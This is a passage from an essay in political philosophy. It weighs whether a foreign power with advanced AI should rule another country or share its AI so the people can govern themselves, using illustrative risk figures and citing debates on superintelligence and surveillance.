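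Such confidence seems hard to justify. A yearly risk of 0.2 per cent means one bad turn every five hundred years on average. Few states have lasted that long, and none has governed foreigners well throughout. Herd's estimate implies an even lower yearly risk, about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent if his 1 to 10 per cent is spread over a century. But his estimate covers only truly horrible results under a ruler with no rivals.

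The example favors self-rule in one respect, by assuming that it never goes badly wrong. Uganda under Amin and China under Mao show that it can. If the people spent one year in ten under a native government worth only 0.10, the average for self-rule would fall to 0.55. That is still above 0.47, but the outsider would break even at a higher level of risk.

The people could be slow to notice a bad turn and still get most of the benefit. If they took ten bad years to dismiss the outsider, the average at the 2 per cent risk would fall only from 0.75 to 0.71. This makes verification look less hopeless, since they would only need to act on large and obvious failures. A bigger worry is that they might forget how to govern. If they managed only 0.40 a year after taking over again, the average would be 0.64, barely better than if they had never let the outsider in.

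They would also need the means to dismiss it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls superintelligence could defeat any opposition, including their own country's army. A treaty clause would not stop such a power. One reader replied that Oppenheimer did not seize power when he had the atomic bomb, and that the builders of superintelligence would probably hand it to their government. That is some comfort to that government's citizens, but as the same reader pointed out, more than 95 per cent of the world's people are not American and would have no say in what happened next.

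An outsider that the people really could dismiss would be more like the foreign experts governments employ than like a foreign ruler. The figures of 0.75 and 0.92 therefore support hiring capable foreigners, but not being ruled by them.

### Ruling with AI or sharing it

If the foreign power's advantage comes from its AI, it could let the people use that AI to govern themselves. The objection from competence compares the outsider's rule with self-government, so its strength depends heavily on whether the self-government has AI too. Suppose shared AI raised the value of self-rule in the example from 0.60 to 0.80. The outsider that nobody can remove would then need a yearly risk below about 0.4 per cent to do better than self-rule over a century.

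A power that refuses to share its AI cannot fairly cite the people's lack of AI as a reason for it to rule them. It would be like a doctor who is the only person able to cure a patient because he keeps the only supply of the medicine locked away.

In the past, a power could say that it had no trained officials to spare, since people such as Hart were scarce and one who worked in Beijing could not also work in London. Software is easier to copy, but it needs computers to run on, and *By Strong Default* notes that the most advanced systems need more expensive hardware with each generation. A power that ruled the country would have to pay for the same computing, though, so cost is a poor reason to rule the country instead of sharing the AI.

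Danger is a better reason for withholding the AI. Herd thinks that AI able to invent new weapons or improve itself would be unsafe in many hands, because one reckless owner might be enough to cause a disaster. cousin_it expects defences to improve along with the weapons and thinks that small groups will not be able to threaten the world. Herd seems right that relying on this is a gamble, since a single weapon with no good defence could cause a disaster. But the danger comes from particular abilities, and a health ministry can run its clinics without AI that helps people make viruses. Companies already give the public access to AI while restricting dangerous uses. A foreign power could do the same for a government, so the danger of weapons is not a reason for it to set the country's taxes.

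Another objection is that the home government might use the AI against its own people. Bullock and colleagues worry that advanced AI could give states far greater powers of surveillance and control and upset the balance between state and society on which liberty depends. A foreign power that gave AI to a ruler like Amin would be sharing it with him rather than with Ugandans. It could instead supply AI to clinics, courts or newspapers and withhold it from the secret police, but this would not always work, because a dictator can take over a clinic's records. It might still be better to share nothing with such a ruler, which is easier to justify than taking his place.

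The home government might also waste the help, as the tax department did with its fraud warnings. The foreign power could then offer trained staff as well as software, or the government could let foreigners run one department for a fixed period. Some of the benefit would probably still be lost. A people may reasonably accept worse administration to keep control, but those who suffer most from bad administration may have had little say in that choice.

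Sharing the AI would leave the country dependent on its supplier, which could raise the price or cut off access during a quarrel. Having two or three competing suppliers would reduce that risk, as would running the software on computers inside the country. A government that kept its own trained officials could also manage for a while without the AI. People under foreign rule could be cut off in the same way, and they would have no government of their own to fall back on.

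People could also learn something about the foreign power's motives by asking it to share its AI. If it wants them to be well governed, it should be glad to help them govern themselves, at least where doing so poses no serious danger. If it offers to rule them but won't share even the systems that run clinics and forecast harvests, they have good reason to suspect that it wants something else.
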